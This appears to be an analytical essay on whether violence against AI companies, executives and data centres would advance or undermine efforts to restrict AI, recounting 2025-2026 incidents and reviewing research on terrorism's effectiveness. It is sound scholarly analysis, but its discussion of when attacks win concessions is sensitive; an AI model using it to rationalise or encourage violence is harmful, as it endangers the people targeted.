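# Would violence against AI development help or hurt efforts to restrict it?

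## What violence has AI development met, and from whom?

Opponents of artificial intelligence (AI) range from residents fighting a single data centre to campaigners demanding a worldwide halt to the most advanced research. Most use council meetings, lobbying, strikes and street protest. Since November 2025, however, a few people have threatened or attacked AI companies, an AI executive, a local politician and the infrastructure the industry relies on. In several of these cases, the attackers or the authorities have cited hostility to AI as a motive.

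People who want legal limits on AI now have a practical reason to ask whether such violence makes those limits more or less likely. In April 2026, organisations that campaign against AI development answered questions about a man who had posted in their online forums and whom prosecutors had just charged with attempted murder. Some months earlier, a co-founder of one of those organisations had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Anyone who suggests this is predicting that violence would work, and scholars have spent decades measuring what it achieved for other movements. Attacks on people are wrong and criminal whether or not they get results, but this research is evidence on whether they do.

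### Who the opponents are and what they want

Most of the demands are for some restriction of AI, meaning any binding limit on building or running AI systems. These limits vary widely in size, and different bodies could impose them.

At the smallest scale, residents want their local council to reject a single data centre. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes their complaints that data centres use a lot of electricity and water and strain power grids in regions that already suffer from drought or ageing equipment. In April 2026, a town of about 12,000 people near St. Louis voted out its incumbent councillors after they approved a data centre project.

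Writers, illustrators, voice actors and musicians say that companies trained AI systems on their work without consent or payment, and that clients now use those systems instead of hiring them. Unions can pursue these complaints through contracts, without new laws. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike, for example, ended with limits on how Hollywood studios may use AI.

Some opponents of AI development fear that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) profiles their two best-known protest groups. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to halt what it calls "dangerous frontier AI" (frontier systems are the most capable of their day). It wants governments to agree on a pause by treaty, since a ban in one country would not stop companies elsewhere. A separate American organisation, PauseAI US, lobbies Congress under its director,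 Holly Elmore, and rejects lawbreaking. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superhuman AI and accepts civil disobedience. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched it in 2024, after Elmore, by her own account, expelled both from PauseAI in a dispute over lawbreaking. Reichstadter later staged a hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic, and in December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises. Both groups run what scholars would call a nonviolent campaign, a sustained series of protests, strikes, boycotts or other unarmed actions towards a stated goal, which can include illegal acts.

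Anti-technology extremists, as defined by Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, ultimately want to eradicate technology. His *A Silent Escalation* (2026) finds such views among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, who tend to regard all technology as one connected machine and AI as its current symbol. Political scientists would call this a maximalist goal, meaning one that would replace a government or change the whole order of a state rather than change one policy. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) notes that some extremist movements borrow anti-technology themes while pursuing goals that have little to do with technology.

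The difference matters for judging success. A concession is a change of policy or conduct by a government or company in the direction a campaign demands. A council that refuses a data centre fully meets the residents' demand but concedes almost nothing to an anarchist who wants to end industrial society.

### The incidents

Political violence is unlawful physical harm to people or property by private persons for a political end. Sabotage is deliberate damage to property or infrastructure without the aim of hurting people. Terrorism is violence or threats by non-state actors, usually against civilians, meant to influence a wider audience, so a credible threat alone can be terrorism. Researchers define terrorism differently. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts only planned violence, or the threat of it, by non-state actors pursuing political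 goals through a broad psychological effect (CSIS 2025).

The recent run of incidents began in November 2025 with two very different cases. In Meudon, outside Paris, an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre. Lubrano (2026) reports in *War Against Technology* that the cell accused the operator of complicity in mass surveillance and in the war in Gaza. In San Francisco, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to its offices and murder people. Kirchner had also allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders, in the internal dispute in which he reportedly spoke of abandoning nonviolence, and then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. When Goldman wrote in mid-April 2026, Kirchner was still missing, so no court had tested the allegations.

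In January 2026 an attack on Berlin's electricity supply left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power. The Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"), an anarchist network with at least 13 attacks since 2011 by Lubrano's count, claimed responsibility and said the attack was aimed at the fossil fuel industry and the power consumption of AI data centres. The network has only recently added AI to its stated reasons for attacks. In 2024 it stopped production for several days at Tesla's car factory near Berlin, and Tesla put the cost at several hundred million euros.

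Six incidents occurred within ten days in April 2026. On 3 April police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old man for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose campaign against technology killed three people in the United States between 1978 and 1996. The suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers. On 7 April anarchist cells claimed responsibility for attacks on a university technology centre under construction in Pisa and on electrical sites near Bourges, in central France, that supply arms factories. In both claims, the cells denounced the ties between technology, research and war.

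Between those dates, on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor who supported a data centre in the city, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Opposition to data centres was already widespread in the county, but according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026), this was the first time it had turned violent. Police told CBS News they believed the shooting was isolated and targeted. They had not identified a suspect, and the FBI was helping them.

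The attack that drew the most attention came on 10 April, when Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, authorities say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. The attack injured no one. According to prosecutors, he had written against AI companies and was carrying a document that listed their executives. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a blog attributed to Moreno-Gama predicted human extinction from AI.

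Local and federal prosecutors filed charges three days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026), and the San Francisco district attorney called the act an attempt on Altman's life. The suspect's public defender said prosecutors had inflated a vandalism case into attempted murder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. On 5 May the suspect pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday reported. In June police were trying to identify a woman they thought might have helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

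At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had been in acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that would allow him to seek diversion, in which treatment replaces prosecution, but that the defence was not then pursuing it. The judge in the state case set the preliminary hearing, at which a Californian court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August. As of the July hearing, both the act and the motive were still allegations. The motive will probably stay in dispute, because a man can be psychotic and still hold sincere political beliefs about AI.

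Two days after the firebombing, two people aged 25 and 23 allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car. Police caught them. The authorities attributed only the firebombing to hatred of AI, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it was unclear whether the two suspects were targeting Altman, although news reports paired the events as attacks on him. Without a political motive, the shooting does not belong in a count of violence against AI.

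PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the firebombing and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI said that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though in one from December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said that he had introduced himself in its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he posted nothing more after being firmly told yes.

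Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that membership does not matter. She thinks people who keep insisting that extinction is imminent should not be surprised when an anxious young follower turns to extreme action, even if nobody in the movement has called for violence. Lubrano answers that it is easy but wrong to conflate people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He also thinks it wrong to blame the violence on the mere existence of such groups. The evidence so far cannot settle this, because it does not show where the accused man got his beliefs. He visited both communities, and one of them turned him away when he raised violence, but several well-known scientists had also been warning of extinction in the mainstream press for years.

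The incidents since then have been attacks on buildings. In September 2026, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, Quebec's AI institute in Montreal, and damaged the premises of a nearby AI company. One slogan called for burning data centres. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

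In November, Amsterdam police arrested between 150 and 200 people at a Microsoft data centre site on suspicion of trespassing. According to the police account in Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, officers seized break-in tools and let the group go on to protest peacefully, but some members then forced their way into the construction site, where police found damage and allegedly stolen goods. The protesters, a coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centers, object to the use of fossil fuel generators and demand a halt to the expansion of AI data centres. Whether the protest was violent depends on the definition of violence. Trespass alone harms nobody, but if the police account is right, some of the people present also committed sabotage.

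### Why nobody has a reliable count

Lubrano notes in both of his 2026 articles that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists. Existing databases sort incidents by ideology, so an arson against a data centre may be labelled "left-wing", "anarchist" or "environmentalist" with no record of its target. Researchers have often classified even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Left-wing and anarchist attacks, mostly against property, made up 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, according to figures Lubrano quotes from Europol, the European Union's police agency. These percentages don't show how many of the attackers cared about AI.

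The CSIS dataset covers 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States, but it ends on 4 July 2025, four months before the threat against OpenAI's offices. By October 2026, CSIS had also published McCabe (2026), *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, which examines the record of anti-AI violence and how new terrorist causes have emerged in the past.

Press reports give a skewed record of attacks, because a firebomb at a famous executive's house makes news around the world and a burnt cable seldom does. Threats are even harder to count. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, found a rise in online threats against people who promote AI, policymakers and companies that build data centres. The most common threat was to sabotage data centres. Very few people who post such threats act on them.

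It is also debatable how closely the incidents are connected. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that the Indianapolis and Altman cases do not by themselves establish a unified movement. Lubrano, discussing the European attacks, sees lone actors and scattered cells, with some coordination among them, converging on similar targets. That seems the fairest reading of the incidents listed above. If it is right, there is no single violent campaign against AI whose effects could be judged by comparing its demands with later laws.

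### The trap in comparing success rates

The record of violence against AI development is short and patchy, so most of the useful evidence has to come from campaigns for other causes. Much of that evidence compares how often violent and peaceful campaigns reached their goals. Such comparisons can mislead badly, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose there are 100 violent campaigns and 100 nonviolent ones, and that using violence doesn't affect a campaign's chance of success. Campaigns with hard goals, such as overthrowing a government, succeed 10% of the time, while those with easy goals, such as changing a local rule, succeed 60% of the time. But groups with hard goals use violence more often, so 80 of the violent campaigns have hard goals, compared with only 20 of the nonviolent ones.

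| | Successes on hard goals | Successes on easy goals | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 violent campaigns | 8 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 20% |
| 100 nonviolent campaigns | 2 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 50% |

Nonviolence has a success rate two and a half times as high in the last column because violent and nonviolent methods are chosen in different circumstances. This kind of misleading difference is called a selection effect. It can also hide a real difference. If violence doubled the chance of success on hard goals, from 10% to 20%, violent campaigns would still succeed only 28 times in 100 (16 hard goals and 12 easy ones), far less often than peaceful ones.

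The obvious remedy is to compare campaigns that had equally hard goals. In the table, this gives the right answer, 10% against 10%. With real campaigns, a researcher has to judge how hard each goal was without looking at the result, and has to allow for other differences, such as how strong the government was or whether the group had already tried peaceful means and failed. Some scholars therefore look for a natural experiment, a study that uses chance variation, such as rainfall on protest days, to separate cause from coincidence. Rain keeps people at home however popular their cause is, so a difference in later votes between rainy and dry places probably comes from the protest itself.

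Both problems apply to AI. Several of the attacks in Europe came from anarchists whose goals no government would grant, so a lack of concessions to them would be weak evidence about whether violence works. Timing, on the other hand, can make violence look more effective than it is. Peaceful opposition to data centres was already strong before the shooting in Indianapolis, and Wilkins cites an estimate that by mid-August 2026 such opposition threatened about $130 billion of investment in the United States. Councils that refuse data centres in the months after an attack might have refused them anyway.

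### Four ways violence could matter

Violence could coerce the people who make decisions. A councillor might change a vote out of fear, or a company might drop a project that has become too expensive to protect. Gibson said after the shooting that he still supported the data centre. After the firebombing, Altman wrote a blog post that granted that fear of AI is justified, called for "new policy" to ease the economic transition, and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. The post does not count as a concession because it is not a change of policy or conduct. Both targets responded publicly within days, but violence may also have a less visible effect by deterring other people from standing for office or proposing a data centre.

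Violence could also change public opinion. Anarchists have long believed in "propaganda of the deed", the idea that a striking act wins attention and imitators. Imitation does seem to occur. Luigi Mangione is accused of killing the head of a health insurer, and Moreno-Gama had reportedly talked of doing the same to technology executives. Violence could instead cause backlash, in which an action meant to advance a cause loses it support or helps its opponents. Lubrano found online comments that cheered the attack on Altman's home, but people who comment on such news are a poor sample of voters.

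A state may respond to violence with repression, meaning arrests, surveillance, bans and force against a movement, which can also affect people who had no part in the violence. This often comes with securitisation, in which officials treat a political issue as a security threat and decisions move from open debate to police, intelligence and military bodies. By June 2026, American agencies were already tracking what they call "anti-tech extremism", according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026). Lubrano argues that governments that lump peaceful critics together with attackers will confirm the extremists' picture of a society built on control and so help them recruit.

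Finally, violence could change how peaceful groups are seen. Scholars call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and its conduct may raise or lower support for the moderate part. Politicians might become more willing to deal with PauseAI once they have seen the alternative, or they might refuse to deal with it at all. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the firebombing happened. When she landed, she faced questions about a man she had no reason to think had much to do with her organisation. Some members of Stop AI worried about being associated with the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five co-leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people something other than violence to do.

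## How often do terrorist groups get what they demand?

For violence to coerce a government or company into restricting AI, the target would have to decide that giving in was better than enduring more attacks. Political scientists have tried to count how often terrorist groups force their targets to give in. In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, several prominent scholars thought this happened quite often.

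### The claim that terrorism pays

The best-known evidence is from Robert Pape's *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003). Pape searched world news reports for every suicide attack between 1980 and 2001 and found 188. He defined terrorism as violence by an organisation other than a national government to spread fear in a target audience, so his count includes attacks on soldiers. Of the 188 attacks, 179 belonged to 16 organised campaigns, 11 of which had ended by 2001. In six of those 11, the target government made a significant policy change in the direction the group wanted.

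Two of the six involved Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia group. American and French troops left Lebanon after its 1983 attacks, and Israeli troops withdrew from much of the country in 1985. In the third, Sri Lanka opened negotiations in 1994 with the Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state. The other three involved Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group. Israel pulled troops out of parts of Gaza in 1994, agreed to leave some West Bank towns in 1995, and released Hamas's spiritual leader, Ahmed Yassin, from prison in 1997.

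Pape thought a success rate of about half was striking, because states that put military or economic pressure on one another succeed less than a third of the time. He considered the two Hezbollah successes and the Sri Lankan talks clear results of the groups' violence, and cited Ronald Reagan, who wrote in his memoirs that the United States could not stay in Lebanon and risk another suicide attack on its Marines. He called the Hamas cases less clear-cut and found no sign that even Hamas credited Yassin's release to its bombs rather than to American and Jordanian pressure. Counting only the three clear cases, the rate falls from 6 in 11 to 3 in 11, or 27%, which is about what he gives for pressure by states. Pape's 2005 book extended the count to 2003. It found seven successes in 13, according to an essay on E-IR, an international relations website.

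Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), cited Pape's figures and opened with "Terrorism often works." They argued that weak groups have reason to exaggerate what they can do, so governments discount their verbal threats. An attack is a costly signal, meaning an act that a bluffer would be unwilling to carry out, and it persuades the government that the group can do damage and will accept the consequences. They write that if al-Qaida had warned on 10 September 2001 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, the warning might have caused concern but would have had nothing like the effect of the attacks.

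Groups also use violence to frighten a population into obedience, provoke reprisals that win them recruits, wreck peace talks, or outdo their rivals. But attrition, in which a group keeps doing damage until the government gives in, is the strategy aimed most directly at winning a demand. Kydd and Walter expect it to work best against a government that has little at stake, cannot retaliate freely and is sensitive to casualties. Britain met all three conditions when it withdrew from Palestine in the 1940s, according to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of this research that draws on the historian Bruce Hoffman's work. Britain was losing interest in staying after the Second World War, could not sustain enough repression to wipe out the Jewish militants, and recoiled when they killed two British sergeants.

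Kydd and Walter rely mostly on examples, and some fit their argument poorly. They define terrorism as violence against civilians, yet their first example of success is the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, which killed soldiers. The Philippines is a better example because the target was a civilian. It brought its troops home from Iraq nearly a month early after insurgents kidnapped a Filipino truck driver. The concession was small, and the government had little at stake.

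### Twenty-eight groups and 42 goals

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms objected that the case for terrorism's effectiveness rested on mathematical models, single case studies and a few famous victories. To avoid choosing groups by their results, he studied all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. The department applies that label to foreign groups that commit premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants. The groups had been active since 1978 on average, which gave them plenty of time to succeed.

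Abrahms looked only at attempts to change government policy and left out violence for ransom or the release of prisoners. He listed each group's stated goals, 42 in all because some groups had several. He then compared each goal with what had happened and rated the outcome as a total success, partial success, limited success or no success.

His scoring rules favoured the groups. He counted partial successes as successes, limited successes as neither successes nor failures, and a goal as a failure only if the group had made no noticeable progress towards it. He credited every success to terrorism, even where something else, such as a peace process, might have contributed, and he did not mark a group down when the response to an attack set it back.

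Even so, the groups achieved only three of the 42 goals, or 7%. Hezbollah fully succeeded twice, driving international peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli forces out in 2000. The Tamil Tigers partly succeeded, controlling the northern and eastern coastal areas of Sri Lanka from 1990 but without a recognised state. For comparison, Abrahms cites a success rate of 34% for economic sanctions, which most scholars consider a weak tool.

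Abrahms thought the most important difference between the groups was whom they attacked. He called a group a guerrilla group if its attacks on military and diplomatic targets outnumbered its attacks on civilian ones, and otherwise classed it as "civilian-centric". Sorting the goals in his paper by each group's main target gives these totals:

| Main target | Goals | Total success | Partial success | Limited success | No success |
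|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 28 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Military | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 42 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 35 |

Groups had total success on 5% of their goals. Counting the Tamil Tigers' partial success raises the rate to 7%, and adding the four limited successes raises it to 17%. Groups that mainly attacked civilians had none of the three successes that Abrahms counted, but they had three of the four limited ones. Al-Qaida saw the United States reduce its forces in Saudi Arabia, and Hamas and Islamic Jihad each made a little progress towards a state in historic Palestine. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), which mainly attacked military targets, had the fourth limited success.

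This is a small sample for a rule about targets. Two groups, Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers, account for all three successes, and nine of the 28 groups mainly attacked military targets. If targets made no difference, there would still be about a one in ten chance that both successful groups came from those nine.

The type of goal also matters. Abrahms separated territorial demands from maximalist ones, which he defines as demands to transform a country's political system or to destroy the country. The groups achieved three of their eight territorial goals and none of their 25 maximalist goals, although three of the 25 saw limited success. Among the territorial goals, groups that mainly attacked military targets achieved three of five, and groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of three. This difference is in the direction Abrahms describes, but it is based on only eight cases.

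### Why attacks on civilians might fail

Abrahms explains the failures with correspondent inference theory, which the psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Jones argued that people infer what someone wanted from the effects of that person's actions. In his example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room has become quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet.

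Attacks on civilians cause deaths, widespread fear, economic damage and a loss of civil liberties. By the same reasoning, the public in the target country concludes that the attackers wanted these effects and aim to destroy its society, whatever they say they are demanding. It then sees no point in conceding to them. Abrahms adds in *Insurgency vs. terrorism*, a short summary of his findings for openDemocracy, that countries instead see attacks on soldiers and state targets as protests against a policy, which a government may abandon once keeping it does too much harm.

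Abrahms tests the theory on three cases. Russia is the most persuasive because public opinion there changed so sharply. During the 1994–1996 war in the breakaway republic of Chechnya, Russians generally understood that the Chechens wanted independence, and about 70% opposed the war. Under that pressure, President Boris Yeltsin accepted a settlement that gave Chechnya something close to independence. In September 1999, bombs in Russian apartment buildings killed 229 civilians, and the public blamed Chechens. Only 15% of Russians polled afterward thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. Six months after the bombings, 73% supported sending troops further into Chechnya and 19% preferred peace talks.

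Nobody has definitively established who planted the bombs, but the theory concerns only what the public believed. A more serious problem is that other things had changed since the first war. Russia soon had a new leader, Vladimir Putin, who described the conflict as a campaign against terrorism, and foreign jihadists had begun to use Chechnya as a refuge. Still, when pollsters asked Russians why they no longer trusted the Chechens to keep a land-for-peace deal, the reason they gave most often was the terrorist acts.

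The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a weaker test. Al-Qaida's best-known demand was that American troops leave Saudi Arabia and the wider Persian Gulf. Only about one American in five agreed that their country's unfair dealings with others might have motivated the attacks, and more blamed hatred of American values than American interference in the Muslim world. The United States then increased its troops in the Gulf fifteenfold. But Abrahms accepts that the United States would never have fully complied with al-Qaida, whatever the public believed, because the region was too important to American interests.

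His third case is the first intifada, a Palestinian uprising against Israeli occupation from December 1987 to January 1991. Only 15% of the demonstrations were violent, and most of the violence was stone-throwing at soldiers. Twenty Israeli civilians died. Yet 80% of Israelis described the Palestinians' methods as mainly violent. 66% thought the uprising was directed against Israel's existence, and 34% thought it was meant to free the West Bank and Gaza. Israelis who saw the methods as violent were more likely to believe the goal was to destroy Israel, whatever their politics.

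That correlation fits the theory, but the causation could run the other way, since people who already feared for Israel's survival may have been quicker to see violence. And in 1993 Israel signed the Oslo accords, which promised land in exchange for peace. Abrahms attributes the accords to American pressure and Israeli worries about ruling a growing Palestinian population. He grants that Palestinian violence also pressed Israel to change the status quo, but argues that the violence convinced Israelis that the Palestinians would not accept two states and so weakened support for the necessary concessions.

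Some evidence goes against Abrahms on this point. *The effectiveness of terrorism* describes a 2009 study in which Gould and Klor found that local terrorist attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory. Support for concessions fell only when violence passed a level it rarely reached. Abrahms also suggests that the inference he describes may fade, because Russians and Americans both became more open over time to reducing their countries' involvement abroad.

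### Larger counts

In 2012 Abrahms studied the question again with a larger sample of 125 violent campaigns, comparing those that attacked civilians with guerrilla campaigns against military targets. Governments were far less likely to make concessions to the campaigns against civilians. According to E-IR, guerrilla campaigns were considerably more likely to achieve their goals, both partly and fully. Abrahms also controlled for each group's fighting capacity, its opponent's strength and the ambition of its goals, and attacks on civilians remained the strongest explanation for failure. This largely answers the complaint that the 2006 result depended on two groups, although controls can only account for differences that researchers think of and can measure.

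The finding concerns attacks on civilians, so some apparent successes for terrorism no longer count once campaigns are sorted by target. According to the book chapter *Terrorism Success Stories Revisited*, the usual examples of terrorism succeeding are the Irgun (a Jewish militant group in British-ruled Palestine), the African National Congress (ANC) in South Africa, and Hezbollah, and all three concentrated on military and other government targets. This is a fair point about killing civilians, but it leaves open whether other kinds of political violence work. Abrahms counts attacks on businesses as attacks on civilians, so an attack on an AI company would belong to the category he found unsuccessful.

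In 2008 Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of RAND, an American research institute, studied many more terrorist groups without separating them by target. According to E-IR, 10% of the groups that had ended since 1968 had won, or 4% of all groups if those still active are included. *The effectiveness of terrorism* gives the more common endings as joining the political process (43%) and disruption by the police (about 40%). Some of the groups that joined politics may have won part of what they wanted by legal means. But Jones and Libicki judged that even among the winners, terrorism usually had little or nothing to do with the result.

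Audrey Kurth Cronin's 2009 study of 457 groups similarly found a success rate below 5%, according to E-IR. Fewer than 18% of the groups ever entered negotiations, and only about a third of the talks led to a peace agreement, so roughly 6% of the groups reached one. *The effectiveness of terrorism* gives a range of 7% to 13% for studies including hers, but that range includes groups that achieved only some of their goals, which probably explains the difference.

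*Do Terrorists Win?* (2016) points out that these success rates mean little without knowing how likely the groups would have been to succeed without terrorism. Some scholars therefore compare rebel groups that use terrorism with similar groups that do not.

### What counts as winning

The political scientist Peter Krause has called the argument over whether terrorism succeeds a "debate that wasn't". He argues that much of the disagreement disappears once researchers use the same measure of success and account for differences in the cases they selected, and that terrorism then appears to be a political strategy that mostly fails.

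How often terrorist groups succeed depends on how success is measured. In 2003 the United States withdrew its combat troops from Saudi Arabia, which met one of al-Qaida's demands. Kydd and Walter list the withdrawal among terrorism's successes. Abrahms rates it as only a limited success, because a few hundred troops left Saudi Arabia while about 150,000 more went to the surrounding region.

Pape and Abrahms also disagree about the Palestinian cases, although they agree on most of the facts. Under the Oslo accords, Israel was supposed to finish withdrawing its troops from Gaza and the town of Jericho by 13 April 1994. A week before the deadline, the two sides were still arguing over the size of the Palestinian police force and over who could prosecute certain crimes. Hamas carried out suicide bombings on 6 and 13 April, killing 15 Israeli civilians. On the day of the second bombing, Prime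 Minister Yitzhak Rabin said Israel's only response was to speed up the negotiations. Five days later, Israel's parliament voted to withdraw, in effect accepting the Palestinian position on both points, and Hamas cancelled three more planned attacks.

Pape concludes that the bombings probably hastened the withdrawal, and he interprets the events of 1995 the same way. Israel had said it could not leave certain West Bank towns before April 1996, but after seven more suicide attacks it agreed to leave them in December 1995.

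Abrahms doesn't count these withdrawals as victories, because Hamas wanted to destroy Israel and establish a state in all of historic Palestine. He points out that the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167% over the period and that by 2006 Hamas had gained only Gaza, less than 2% of the land it claimed. Pape also mentions the growth of the settlements and doesn't dispute that the gains were small. He asks whether violence changed what the government did, while Abrahms asks whether the group reached its goal.

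Pape's question is closer to what campaigners against AI would want to know, since a partial restriction could matter a great deal to them. It is also harder to answer, because it requires knowing what Israel would have done without the bombings. Israel had already signed an agreement to withdraw, and the dispute was partly about timing. The same bombings can also support the opposite conclusion, since *The effectiveness of terrorism* cites Hamas's suicide attacks as an example of spoiling, meaning violence that obstructs peace talks. If an attack counts as a success both when it speeds up talks and when it stalls them, almost any result will seem to show that terrorism works.

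A government might also grant a group's wider community something far short of the group's own demands. Abrahms's method would record such a case as a failure or a limited success. He replies that terrorists and the moderates on their side usually share the same goals and disagree only about methods. That is plausible for nationalist movements, where Pape found the same thing, but less so for revolutionaries, whose sympathisers might settle for much less than a revolution.

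Terrorism does better by measures other than policy change. Eighteen months after Palestinian terrorists killed 11 Israeli Olympians in Munich in 1972, the United Nations invited Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, to address its General Assembly. Abrahms accepts that terrorism often wins attention and support, but he doesn't count this as success because he is measuring changes in the target government's policy. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who found few cases where the publicity was worth much except as an end in itself.

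Violence can also keep an organisation going. Krause distinguishes a group's strategic goals, the political changes it demands, from its organisational goals, such as gaining strength and surviving. E-IR gives the example of Shining Path, a communist group in Peru that may have benefited its members without bringing the country any closer to communism. Such benefits could help explain why groups persist with a method that seldom wins their demands, but they are of little use to someone who only wants a law passed.

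### Who is missing from the lists

Abrahms chose the State Department's list so that famous victories would not inflate his success rate, but the list leaves out groups that had ended before 2001. Some of these had given up or collapsed, and including them would probably lower the rate. Others, such as the Irgun, had won and stopped fighting, and including them would raise it. Jones and Libicki's 10% figure avoids this problem by covering groups that had ended, but it excludes those still fighting.

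The list covers only foreign organisations, so it leaves out domestic American groups, and most of the groups on it want much more than a change in regulation. Kydd and Walter sorted the 42 groups on the 2005 version by goal, with some groups in more than one category. Thirty-one wanted to replace a government and 19 wanted territory. Only four, including al-Qaida, wanted a change of policy, and all four also wanted to replace a government. Kydd and Walter warn that the list is not representative of terrorist groups in general.

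Abrahms's data include nine goals that he calls idiosyncratic because they concern neither territory nor the political system. These are the closest his data come to single-issue demands, and the groups achieved none of them. But six of the nine were about American alliances or wars, which governments guard far more closely than the rules for a particular industry, so the result is weak evidence of how a government would treat a demand to limit AI.

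Kydd and Walter give a closer parallel from outside the list. Some opponents of abortion in the United States have killed doctors to deter others from performing abortions. Kydd and Walter call this goal social control, because the killers want to change the behaviour of individuals rather than state policy. None of the groups on the list appeared to pursue it. A study that scores government policy would not count it as a success if a doctor stopped performing abortions or a developer dropped plans for a data centre.

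Pape scored only organised campaigns, so his results also leave out lone attackers and the nine isolated attacks in his data. He argues that attacks coerce governments less through the damage already done than through the expectation of more, and he found that groups often suspended their attacks when a government made concessions. A lone attacker in custody can neither threaten further attacks nor offer to stop, and he has no authority to call off strangers who imitate him.

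## Do groups that use terrorism do better than similar groups that do not?

Abrahms found that terrorist groups reached 7% of their goals. We can only judge whether that is a good or poor result by comparing it with the share reached by similar groups that avoided terrorism.

A fair test would compare groups that faced similar obstacles but made different choices about terrorism. Civil wars come closest to allowing this, because many rebel groups fight their governments in the same years and only some of them use terrorism. Political scientist Page Fortna of Columbia University also notes in Defense One's *How Terrorism Prolongs Conflict But Loses the War* (2015) that most terrorism happens in civil wars and fights over territory.

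### Rebels who bombed civilians and rebels who did not

Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* compares 104 rebel groups that fought in civil wars between 1989 and 2004. She classed a group as terrorist if it ran a systematic campaign of indiscriminate violence against civilians to influence a wider audience. Her measure picks out high-casualty campaigns and excludes rebels who killed only particular civilians, such as suspected informers.

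In Fortna's study, none of the groups that used terrorism won its war outright. Rebels seldom win even without terrorism, so this is weak evidence by itself. But groups using terrorism were less likely to reach a peace agreement, which usually gives rebels something. That result matters more to anyone who would settle for part of what they want. Wars with terrorism also last longer.

Fortna explains these results by arguing that terrorism helps a rebel group survive at the expense of its cause. Attacks on civilians take few resources, and a government struggles to wipe out a small group that can strike and hide, so rebels who would lose an open battle can keep going for years. But bombing public places does not take or hold territory, and it makes a settlement harder to reach. She concludes that terrorism's disadvantages "generally outweigh its advantages".

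*Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters* (Coe, Schram and Yoo, 2024) cites a later article in which Fortna found little evidence that weak rebel groups are more likely to use terrorism. That counts against the objection that weak rebels turn to terrorism because they have no better option, and then lose because they are weak. Some governments refuse to bargain with any rebels, and that refusal may drive the rebels to terrorism, which is harder to rule out. In those wars the lack of an agreement would be a cause of the terrorism as well as a result.

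### More attacks, more talks

Jakana Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014) provides evidence on the other side. She followed 106 African rebel groups from 1989 to 2010 and recorded, for each month of fighting, whether the government held formal talks with the group and whether it conceded any of the group's demands. She took her data on attacks from the Global Terrorism Database, a worldwide archive of incidents, and counted only domestic attacks that caused damage or casualties. She compared the number of attacks in one month with the government's talks and concessions in the next.

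With other factors at their average values, a group that had carried out no attacks had about a 30% chance of talks the following month. One attack raised the odds by about 16%, which made the chance roughly 33%. Six attacks raised the chance to 50%, the same as for rebels stronger than their government. Ten attacks about doubled the chance from its original 30%, and 20 raised it to 88%.

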